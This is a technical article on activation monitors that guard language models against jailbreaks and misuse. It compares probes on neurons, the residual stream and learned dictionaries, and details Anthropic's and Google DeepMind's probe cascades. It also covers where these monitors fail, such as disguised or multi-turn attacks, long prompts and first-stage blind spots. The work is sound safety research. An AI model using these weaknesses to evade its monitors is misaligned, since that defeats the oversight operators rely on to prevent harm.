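# What an activation monitor should read: neurons, the residual stream or a learned dictionary

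## What an activation monitor is and the three things it can read

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs beside a language model and reads the model's activations. These are the many thousands of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in order to predict the next one. The monitor combines some of them into a score, and a high score triggers an alarm that the request may be harmful, the prompt may be a jailbreak (written to get around the model's safety training), or the answer may be a lie. The operator can then refuse the request or send it for a closer check.

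The main advantage of an activation monitor is that it needs little extra computation, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the whole conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that this can up to double the computation if the second model is about as capable as the first. Google DeepMind now runs activation monitors in Gemini to guard against misuse for cyberattacks, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built one into a jailbreak defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

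*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a fixed model's activations are a deterministic function of its input, so a classifier with unlimited power and the same input could always do at least as well as one that reads the activations. Reading activations is convenient because the model has already done most of the work of turning words into something a simple classifier can use.

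A builder still has to choose whether the monitor reads individual neurons, the residual stream, or the entries of a dictionary learned from the activations. These three are more closely related than their names suggest.

### One layer of a transformer

Current language models are nearly all transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters as a vector of d numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Write r_prev for its value before a layer and r for its value after:

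r = r_prev + a + m

Here a is the output of attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The other term, m, comes from the MLP, which processes every token separately. It takes x = r_prev + a, multiplies it by a matrix W_up into a much wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function φ to each hidden value, and multiplies the result by W_down to return to d dimensions:

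h = φ(W_up x),  m = W_down h

A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (Newer models use gated versions that multiply two hidden vectors together. The equations also leave out a rescaling step on the input of each block, which does not affect the sums.)

The entries of h are the neurons. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use the word only for values taken just after an elementwise nonlinearity. They write the MLP's output m as the sum of h_i v_i over all neurons, where v_i is the column of W_down that corresponds to neuron i. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

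### Privileged bases and superposition

A monitor might read single neurons rather than single coordinates of the residual stream because only the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning a set of coordinates that the architecture makes special. Every component reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate all the residual vectors and counter-rotate those matrices, the model computes exactly the same function with different coordinates, so there is no reason for any particular coordinate to mean anything. We can't rotate the MLP's hidden layer this way, because the effect of ReLU depends on the axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the vector becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

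In practice, a few residual coordinates can have extreme values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a small model. They ruled out normalisation and numerical precision as causes, and provisionally attribute the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

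A privileged basis makes it possible for a neuron to respond to a single feature (roughly, a recognisable property of the text), but doesn't guarantee it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

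In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it kept more than two, in overlapping directions. Rarity matters because overlapping features can interfere when they are active together. Suppose five features point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart, and only the first is active, at strength 1. The reading is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 sets all four false readings to zero and leaves 0.69 of the true one. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, that feature reads 0.62, which the bias doesn't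 fully cancel, so superposition works as long as such coincidences are uncommon.

If models store features like this, the right list of features has more directions than dimensions, with only a few active at a time, so neither the neurons nor the residual coordinates are that list. Finding it is an old problem called dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. They extracted dictionaries of various sizes from 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

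Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the premise is still a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two of them, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors the neuron that responds to two features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that features heavily share neurons in early layers, but that some neurons in middle layers seem dedicated to a single feature, such as Python code. Later work reports that neurons are about as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

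Superposition causes fewer problems for a monitor than for someone trying to understand the whole model, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can read any direction in the residual stream, whether or not it lines up with an axis. Superposition is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust a monitor that reads one neuron than one that reads the residual stream, where overlap between features only adds noise.

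### Three monitors, two identities

Each monitor computes a score for each token. The residual monitor takes a weighted sum of the whole residual vector, w·r. The neuron monitor takes u·h, where u is zero except on the neurons that the builder chose. The dictionary monitor first computes the latents, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

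f = g(W_enc(r − b_pre) + b_enc)

with W_enc the encoder matrix, b_pre and b_enc learned offsets and g a nonlinearity, traditionally ReLU. Its score is c·f, with c zero except on the chosen latents.

Now substitute the layer equation into the residual score:

w·r = w·r_prev + w·a + w·(W_down h) = w·r_prev + w·a + (W_down^T w)·h

The last term is a weighted sum of neurons, in which neuron i has the weight w·v_i, so a residual monitor reads every neuron in the layer. Since r_prev is a sum of earlier outputs, the monitor also reads the neurons of all earlier layers and everything that attention added. But it cannot set each neuron's weight independently, because the d numbers in w fix the weights of a far larger number of neurons.

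For the second identity, remove g from the dictionary monitor:

c·(W_enc(r − b_pre) + b_enc) = (W_enc^T c)·r + c·(b_enc − W_enc b_pre)

This is a residual monitor with weights W_enc^T c, plus a constant that merely shifts the threshold. However large the dictionary, a linear readout of a linear encoder can express nothing that a plain residual monitor cannot. (If the dictionary encodes h instead of r, the same algebra gives a neuron monitor.)

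### The same token, three ways

Suppose a model has two residual dimensions, three neurons and ReLU throughout. A token reaches the MLP with x = (2, 1). The rows of W_up are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), so the neurons have values 2, 1 and −1 before the ReLU and h = (2, 1, 0) after it. The neurons write along v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1, 1) and v₃ = (1, 2). The MLP therefore adds 2v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) to x, which gives r = (3, 2).

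A residual monitor with w = (2, −1) scores 6 − 2 = 4. x contributes 3 of this and the MLP contributes 1. The first identity also gives 1 for the MLP, since the implied neuron weights are (2, −3, 0) and 2·2 − 3·1 + 0 = 1. The third neuron doesn't affect this monitor's score because its output direction is at right angles to w.

A neuron monitor that gives the first neuron weight 1, the second weight 0 and the third weight 4 scores 2. No residual monitor can copy it, because residual weights w = (p, q) are equivalent to neuron weights (p, q − p, p + 2q). Giving the second neuron weight 0 requires p = q, which puts the other two weights in the ratio 1 to 3 instead of the required 1 to 4.

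For the dictionary, let b_pre = (1, 1), let the rows of W_enc be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and set every entry of b_enc to −1. Before the ReLU the four latents are 1, 0, −2 and 2, so f = (1, 0, 0, 2). A monitor that puts weight 2 on the first latent and 1 on the third scores 2. Without the ReLU it would score 2·1 − 2 = 0. With W_enc^T c = (1, 1) and a constant of −5, the second identity also gives 3 + 2 − 5 = 0.

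The ReLU also lets the monitor make distinctions that no weighted sum of r can. A second token at r = (0, 4) gets a score of 3 from the same monitor, and a token halfway between it and the first, at (1.5, 3), gets 0.5. With the threshold at 1, the monitor flags the first two tokens but not the one between them. A weighted sum that flagged both would also flag the midpoint, because its score there is always the average of the other two scores.

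Any real difference in performance must therefore come from something other than the dictionary's size. One source is nonlinearity, though a builder can also get that by putting a small neural network on the residual stream. Another is sparsity. A monitor limited to a few neurons or latents has fewer weights to fit and fewer accidental correlations to pick up, but it may leave out something useful.

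Each step also loses information. The neuron patterns (3, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both write (1, 2) to the stream, so a monitor reading the MLP's output cannot distinguish them. The dictionary gives the residual vectors (1, 1) and (1.5, 1) the same reading, with all four latents at zero, although the residual monitor above scores them 1 and 2.

A residual monitor learns its direction entirely from labelled examples. A dictionary's encoder is trained on activations from unlabelled text (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors), so the classifier on top may have less left to learn. That helps only if the dictionary contains a feature close to the concept the monitor should detect.

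### From token scores to an alarm

The remaining difference is in pooling, which turns one value per token into one value per text. Suppose ten tokens in a text of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. The mean can hide a short harmful passage, while the maximum can flag a whole text because of one token's unusually high score. Kramár and colleagues describe a compromise that takes the maximum of a running average, where each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. Another compromise is to learn from the activations how much weight to give each token.

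The order of pooling and summing also matters. Averaging over tokens before or after a weighted sum gives the same answer, so the second identity holds under mean pooling, but it does not generally hold under max pooling. If one latent reaches 1 on the first token, another reaches 1 on the second, and both are otherwise 0, adding their separate maxima gives 2, while the highest single-token sum is 1. Two monitors can therefore differ only because one takes the maximum before summing and the other takes it after.

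The monitor flags a text when its pooled score is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

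AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can be badly misleading about how well one works in practice. A monitor that scores every harmful text above 95% of the benign ones and below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches nothing at a false positive rate of 1%. A second monitor that scores half the harmful texts above every benign one, and the other half above 90% of the benign ones, also has an AUROC of 0.95, but it can catch half the harmful texts with no false positives.

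Traffic makes the low end decisive. Suppose a service receives 10 million benign requests a day and 1,000 harmful ones, and its monitor catches 900 of those (invented round figures, with the detection rate held constant for simplicity):

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 556 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 11 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | about 6 |

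*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives detection rates at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most prompts in real traffic are benign. Even 1% would be far too high if every alarm blocked a user. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. On 10 million requests, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. A first-stage monitor can flag more if it only passes cases to a classifier that uses more compute. An earlier version of the system sent about a tenth of traffic to the second stage.

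Gao's tests show the same gap between ranking and alarms. A monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold certified for at most 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases at the 5% false-alarm setting. The AgentDojo test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but its size alone is unlikely to explain why the monitor caught nothing.

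Rates also depend heavily on which benign texts the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of cases were attacks. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, was 11.7% against ordinary benign runs and 3.9% against benign runs that resemble attacks. The response false positive rates of 0.01% to 0.04% in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) therefore call for some caution, because they come from collections such as school mathematics and basic programming problems, which look nothing like an attack.

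Two further problems make a low false alarm rate hard to maintain. First, an agent may trigger many checks in one task. With a 5% false alarm rate per check, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Second, certifying a threshold requires independent benign examples. By Gao's formula, a 5% limit at 95% confidence needs at least 59, and a 0.1% limit needs about 3,000. These examples are only enough to set the threshold and don't guarantee that harmful activity will score above it.

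## Residual-stream probes and the systems that use them

Anthropic's jailbreak probe and Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini, the two production monitors with the fullest public descriptions, both read the residual stream. Both teams had the same problem, because their labels describe a whole text but the harmful part may be only a few tokens. Anthropic addressed this mainly through the training loss, and Google DeepMind mainly through pooling.

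### Anthropic's all-layer probe

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built has to work while the model is still writing, so that the system can cut off an answer partway. It therefore needs a usable score at every token, covering the prompt and the answer so far (together, the exchange). At token t it takes the activation vectors of all L layers, joins them end to end, and computes one weighted sum:

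ψ_t = [φ_t(1); φ_t(2); …; φ_t(L)],  z_t = W·ψ_t + b

The score z_t is a logit. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful, so a logit of 0 means 50%.

Joining the layers gives the probe a freedom that a single-layer probe lacks. Write r_ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ, r₀ for the token's starting vector and Δ_k for the update that layer k adds. A probe on one layer must apply the same weights to every update made so far. A probe with separate weights w_ℓ for each layer computes

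Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·r_ℓ = u₁·r₀ + Σ_k u_k·Δ_k,  with u_k = w_k + w_(k+1) + … + w_L

Training can set each w_ℓ independently, so the u_k can take any values too. The probe can therefore weight each layer's contribution separately and use information that a later layer cancels out. This requires fitting L times as many weights.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training recipe in two ways. First, they averaged the logits over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

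z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

This smoothing makes a single stray token much less likely to flag a whole text. Much shorter and much longer windows both did worse.

Second, they changed how much each position counts in the loss. The standard loss at one position, binary cross-entropy (BCE), is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p = σ(z̄_t). Instead of a plain average over positions, they used

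loss = Σ_t ω_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)),  ω_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label of the whole exchange. The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest logits.

The softmax weighting is meant for cases like two exchanges that open with the same innocent paragraph, where only one later turns harmful. The opening is then labeled 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other. If p is the probability of harm the probe assigns to the opening, its expected loss under a plain average is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = ½. The probe would therefore learn to give innocent text a 50% chance of being harmful. With the softmax weights, positions with low logits count for almost nothing, so the probe can score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss, and respond only when the harmful part begins.

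In a harmless exchange, the weights have the opposite effect. One confident false alarm takes nearly all the weight, which suits a system where a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. Suppose the smoothed logits at three positions are −4, −4 and 4. If the exchange is harmful, the plain average loss is 2.68 and the weighted loss is 0.02, because the third position, where the probe detects the harm, gets nearly all the weight. If the exchange is harmless, the plain average is 1.35 and the weighted loss is 4.02. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would lose this asymmetry, because it would penalize confident harmless scores on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange.

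In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average:

s_t = α z_t + (1 − α) s_(t−1)

The moving average needs one stored number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not train the probe with it, so the smoothing in use differs slightly from the smoothing during training.

They tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data, and every classifier's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every smaller set of layers did worse. The probe almost matched a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat one about a third of that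 size. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither training change, and either change alone reduced their success rate.

That is a strong result for a weighted sum, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. It was also tested on a fixed collection of attacks, so nobody had adapted them to this probe.

Simpler probes had performed worse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), tested single-layer probes on prompts about biological weapons. Their better probes performed between two fine-tuned text classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier they tried, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model.

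### Why the probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, the combination missed far fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the Haiku-based classifier with a second text classifier helped only modestly, although the second classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of v(1 + ρ)/2. As hypothetical examples, averaging removes 5% of the variance at ρ = 0.9 and 35% at ρ = 0.3. On the red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers.

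All three learned from the same distribution of examples, so the difference probably comes from the representations they use. A text classifier is a separate model that builds its own representation of the exchange, with all its weights tuned to the task. The probe can only reweight what the guarded model has already computed in order to answer. The guarded model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can help, even when a smaller model can't, so its activations should contain some trace of that meaning. Conversely, a distinction that matters to the policy but not to the answer may be missing from the activations entirely. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the correlations establish that the errors differ but provide little evidence about which signals cause the difference.

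### The production cascade

Anthropic's production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and if the score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 scores it as well. The system then decides on

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

so the probe keeps slightly more than half the say even after escalation. In a shadow deployment on live traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

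Simple arithmetic explains most of the saving. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the compute a cascade uses as c₁ + f·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Anthropic's previous cascade used a language model as its first stage, which needed about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055, or 8 times less. The previous cascade already used 5.4 times less compute than a single exchange classifier that reads everything, partly because its second-stage model was more efficient. Multiplying the two reductions gives the factor of about 40 that Cunningham and colleagues report.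 Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

| System | Compute overhead, last generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
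| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% is less impressive than the saving in compute. Anthropic's later implementation of the previous-generation design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the one with the probe.

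Red-teamers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. No attack succeeded on all eight. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time (if attempts are independent). The single exchange classifier had two in 226,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from one in 198,000. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic greatly reduced the system's compute without any visible loss of robustness, but it is weaker evidence that the probe made the system more robust.

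A cascade also has a weakness that averaging cannot fix. An exchange that scores low on the probe never reaches the second stage, so the second stage cannot catch anything the probe misses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that attackers might concentrate on the first stage.

### Why short training texts are a problem for long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt, at one layer halfway through the model. The researchers chose a single layer partly because its activations are small enough to store on disk and reuse, which makes it quick to try many designs. Anthropic's all-layer probes, by contrast, work better with activations recomputed during training.

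Storage becomes a problem again with long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the activations for a training set of such prompts don't fit in the memory of the accelerator chips. Training on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, and found that this depended mostly on pooling.

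Apart from the linear probes, their designs first pass each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector y_j. Each design then has several heads with their own learned vectors. A value vector v determines how harmful a token looks, and in some designs a query vector q determines how much the token counts. For one head and a prompt of n tokens, the scores are:

| Pooling | Score |
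|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j |
| Attention | Σ_j e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j e^(q·y_j) |
| MultiMax | max_j v·y_j |
| Rolling mean | the attention formula within each window of 10 consecutive tokens, then the maximum over windows |

Suppose a prompt contains ten consecutive harmful tokens, each with a value of 4, and every other token has a value of −1. Let q·y be 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a benign one. With a threshold of 0, the prompt should score above 0 however long it is.

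| Prompt length in tokens | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.50 | 3.97 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | −0.95 | 2.00 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 4 | 4 |

The mean fails by the time the prompt reaches 1,000 tokens. Attention works on longer prompts, but its advantage of 148 to 1 is fixed while the number of benign tokens keeps growing, so in this example its score turns negative at about 5,900 benign tokens. Training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn a larger ratio.

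The same dilution shows up when an attention probe runs token by token. Kramár and colleagues derive an update that needs only two stored numbers per head, the current score A and the logarithm of the total weight so far:

A_new = A + β (v·y − A),  β = e^(q·y) / (total weight including the new token)

This is a moving average whose rate depends on the token. But the total weight only grows, so a harmful request moves the score much less at the end of a long prompt than at the start.

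With a maximum, the risk of a false alarm from a stray token grows with the length of the prompt. If one benign token in a million exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of a million tokens 63% of the time. Rolling means are a compromise. With equal attention weights, one stray token at 4 among nine at −1 averages −0.5 and stays below the threshold. (If the stray token also attracts most of the attention, the window protects much less.)

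The measured results follow this pattern. The long test prompts combined large amounts of code with either a harmful request or an ordinary coding question:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
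| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

A version of MultiMax with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long benign prompts. The rolling-mean probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments, didn't need training on long prompts and performed nearly as well as the attention probe that had it.

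They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, to search for a probe design. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and found one that also takes maxima over tokens. That design had a test error of 2.53% and was not distinguishable from the rolling-mean probe in a comparison across random training seeds.

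### How far to trust the error figures

The last column of the table is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary benign prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, so a figure of 2.64% doesn't mean that the probe catches 97% of attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

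The ranking of classifiers also depends on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with missed attacks counting a fifth as much, and chose new thresholds to suit. The rolling-mean probe then had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The plain attention probe's error was 0.94%, close to the best results, even though it missed 92% of long attacks. An operator concerned about long prompts would need to check the results on that test set separately.

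The table probably also understates what a well-trained linear probe can do. On twelve public datasets, using activations from the open model Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe from the same training code had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression, also a linear method, had reached 0.944 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes, and their linear probes for Gemini may have the same problem. Better weights would not fix mean pooling's failure on long prompts, though, because averaging would still dilute the signal. Anthropic's probe, which is linear but uses all the layers and was trained with a different loss, did nearly as well as a fine-tuned language model.

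On the public datasets, which contain no shift to longer texts, the plain attention probe did as well as anything else, with a median AUROC of 0.975. The rolling windows thus seem to correct specifically for texts being longer in use than in training, so a builder whose prompts are all short may not need them.

### The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google DeepMind's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, uses two thresholds. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. It sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only if the score falls in between, and then uses Flash's answer instead of averaging the two results. The probe alone can therefore trigger an alarm, whereas Anthropic's design requires a second check.

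With the best thresholds, this cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone (2.04%) at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues report that about 8% of prompts go to Flash in their main results but about 3% in an appendix, so the share is a little uncertain. A fiftieth of the cost fits the lower figure better, unless the prompts sent to Flash are shorter than average. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

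A weak classifier in front of a stronger one can improve on the stronger one alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had seen the same effect in their own cascades and attributed it to uncorrelated errors. With a low enough first threshold, the probe clears many benign prompts that the language model would have flagged by mistake, and few real attacks. They add that this may not hold against someone who looks for prompts that the probe clears.

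### What the deployed probes read

Kramár and colleagues state that their probes read residual-stream activations. Cunningham and colleagues refer only to "intermediate activations", but the vectors they describe have the model's hidden dimension at each layer. This matches the width of the residual stream, whereas the MLP hidden layer is wider.

Later documents from Anthropic, which give fewer technical details, show that the approach has spread from weapons to cyberattacks. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced cyber-specific probes with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at first for detection and possibly later for blocking. By June the probes were part of a blocking system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates some of it to a language model, which classifies it using the probe's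 output as one input. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so an agent can do a fair amount of work before it is flagged.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same two stages and mentions "monitoring linear probes". Neither this card nor the June card specifies the layers or the kind of activation. The probe escalates "suspicious" traffic in the June card and "cyber related" traffic in the September card. If the change of wording is deliberate, the first stage has moved towards recognising a topic, which is easier for a linear probe than judging intent.

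None of this shows whether the residual stream is the best thing to read. Every probe in both papers' main experiments reads the same kind of activation, and the appendices don't compare it with others. In their appendices, Cunningham and colleagues vary the loss, the window length and the mixing weights, while Kramár and colleagues change the model and the datasets. Neither paper tests a probe on individual neurons or on the latents of a learned dictionary, and both mention sparse autoencoders only in their reviews of related work.

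## Monitors that read individual neurons

Most research on neuron monitors is about detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but factually wrong answers. The method is much the same in every study. Researchers record the neurons' activations on labelled texts, rank the neurons by how well they separate the two classes, keep the best k, and fit a threshold (for one neuron) or a small classifier (for several). A classifier limited to k neurons is called a k-sparse probe.

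### Ranking half a million neurons

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that appears in several of these studies, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. The simplest way to rank them is by class difference, the gap between a neuron's mean activation on harmful texts and its mean on harmless ones. Another way is to compute an AUROC for each neuron alone. Sort all the texts by neuron i's activation, and let R_i be the sum of the ranks of the n₁ harmful texts among the n₀ harmless ones. Then

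A_i = (R_i − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀)

The neuron's score is the larger of A_i and 1 − A_i, because a neuron that becomes less active on harmful texts is as useful as one that becomes more active.

Class difference and AUROC can rank neurons differently. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the harmful texts and 0 on everything else. Its class difference is 1, but its AUROC is only 0.55. Another neuron has an activation of 0.4 on every harmful text and 0.2 on every harmless one, so its class difference is 0.2 and its AUROC is 1. The second neuron is the better detector, as its higher AUROC indicates, but the first is still somewhat useful in an alarm because it catches a tenth of the harmful texts with no false positives.

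Both methods score each neuron alone, so they may keep ten neurons that all respond to the same thing. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty avoids this by fitting all the neurons together. It adds λ Σ|θ_i| to the loss, where θ_i is the weight on neuron i. This sets a weight to exactly zero unless the neuron improves the fit by more than the penalty, which a near-duplicate of another neuron rarely does. However, which of several near-duplicates is kept depends on small chance differences in training. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) retrained such classifiers with five random seeds. On average, the neurons selected by both of two runs made up only 47% of those selected by either.

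A search this large also finds neurons that look good by chance. If all 458,752 neurons were independent noise, the best would still reach an AUROC of about 0.69 on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and about 0.56 on 1,000 of each. A builder therefore has to test the monitor on texts that weren't used to rank the neurons.

### The contribution measure

A neuron can have a large activation and still add little to the layer's output if its output vector v_i is short. Several of the hallucination studies therefore use a neuron's contribution, which compares the length of what the neuron adds with the length of the whole MLP output m:

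c_i = |h_i| ‖v_i‖ / ‖m‖

In the earlier three-neuron example, h was (2, 1, 0), the first two neurons wrote along (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and m was (1, 1). The contributions are therefore 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, √2/√2 = 1 and 0. They add up to more than 1 because the neurons' outputs partly cancel, so a contribution is not a share of the total.

A classifier that reads this measure can absorb the length of v_i into the neuron's weight, because that length is the same on every token. Only the division by ‖m‖ and the loss of the sign affect what the classifier can learn. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared probes that read contributions with probes that read only the gate, one of the two factors in each neuron's activation. The AUROCs were within 0.003 of each other in almost every comparison.

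### H-Neurons and transfer to new subjects

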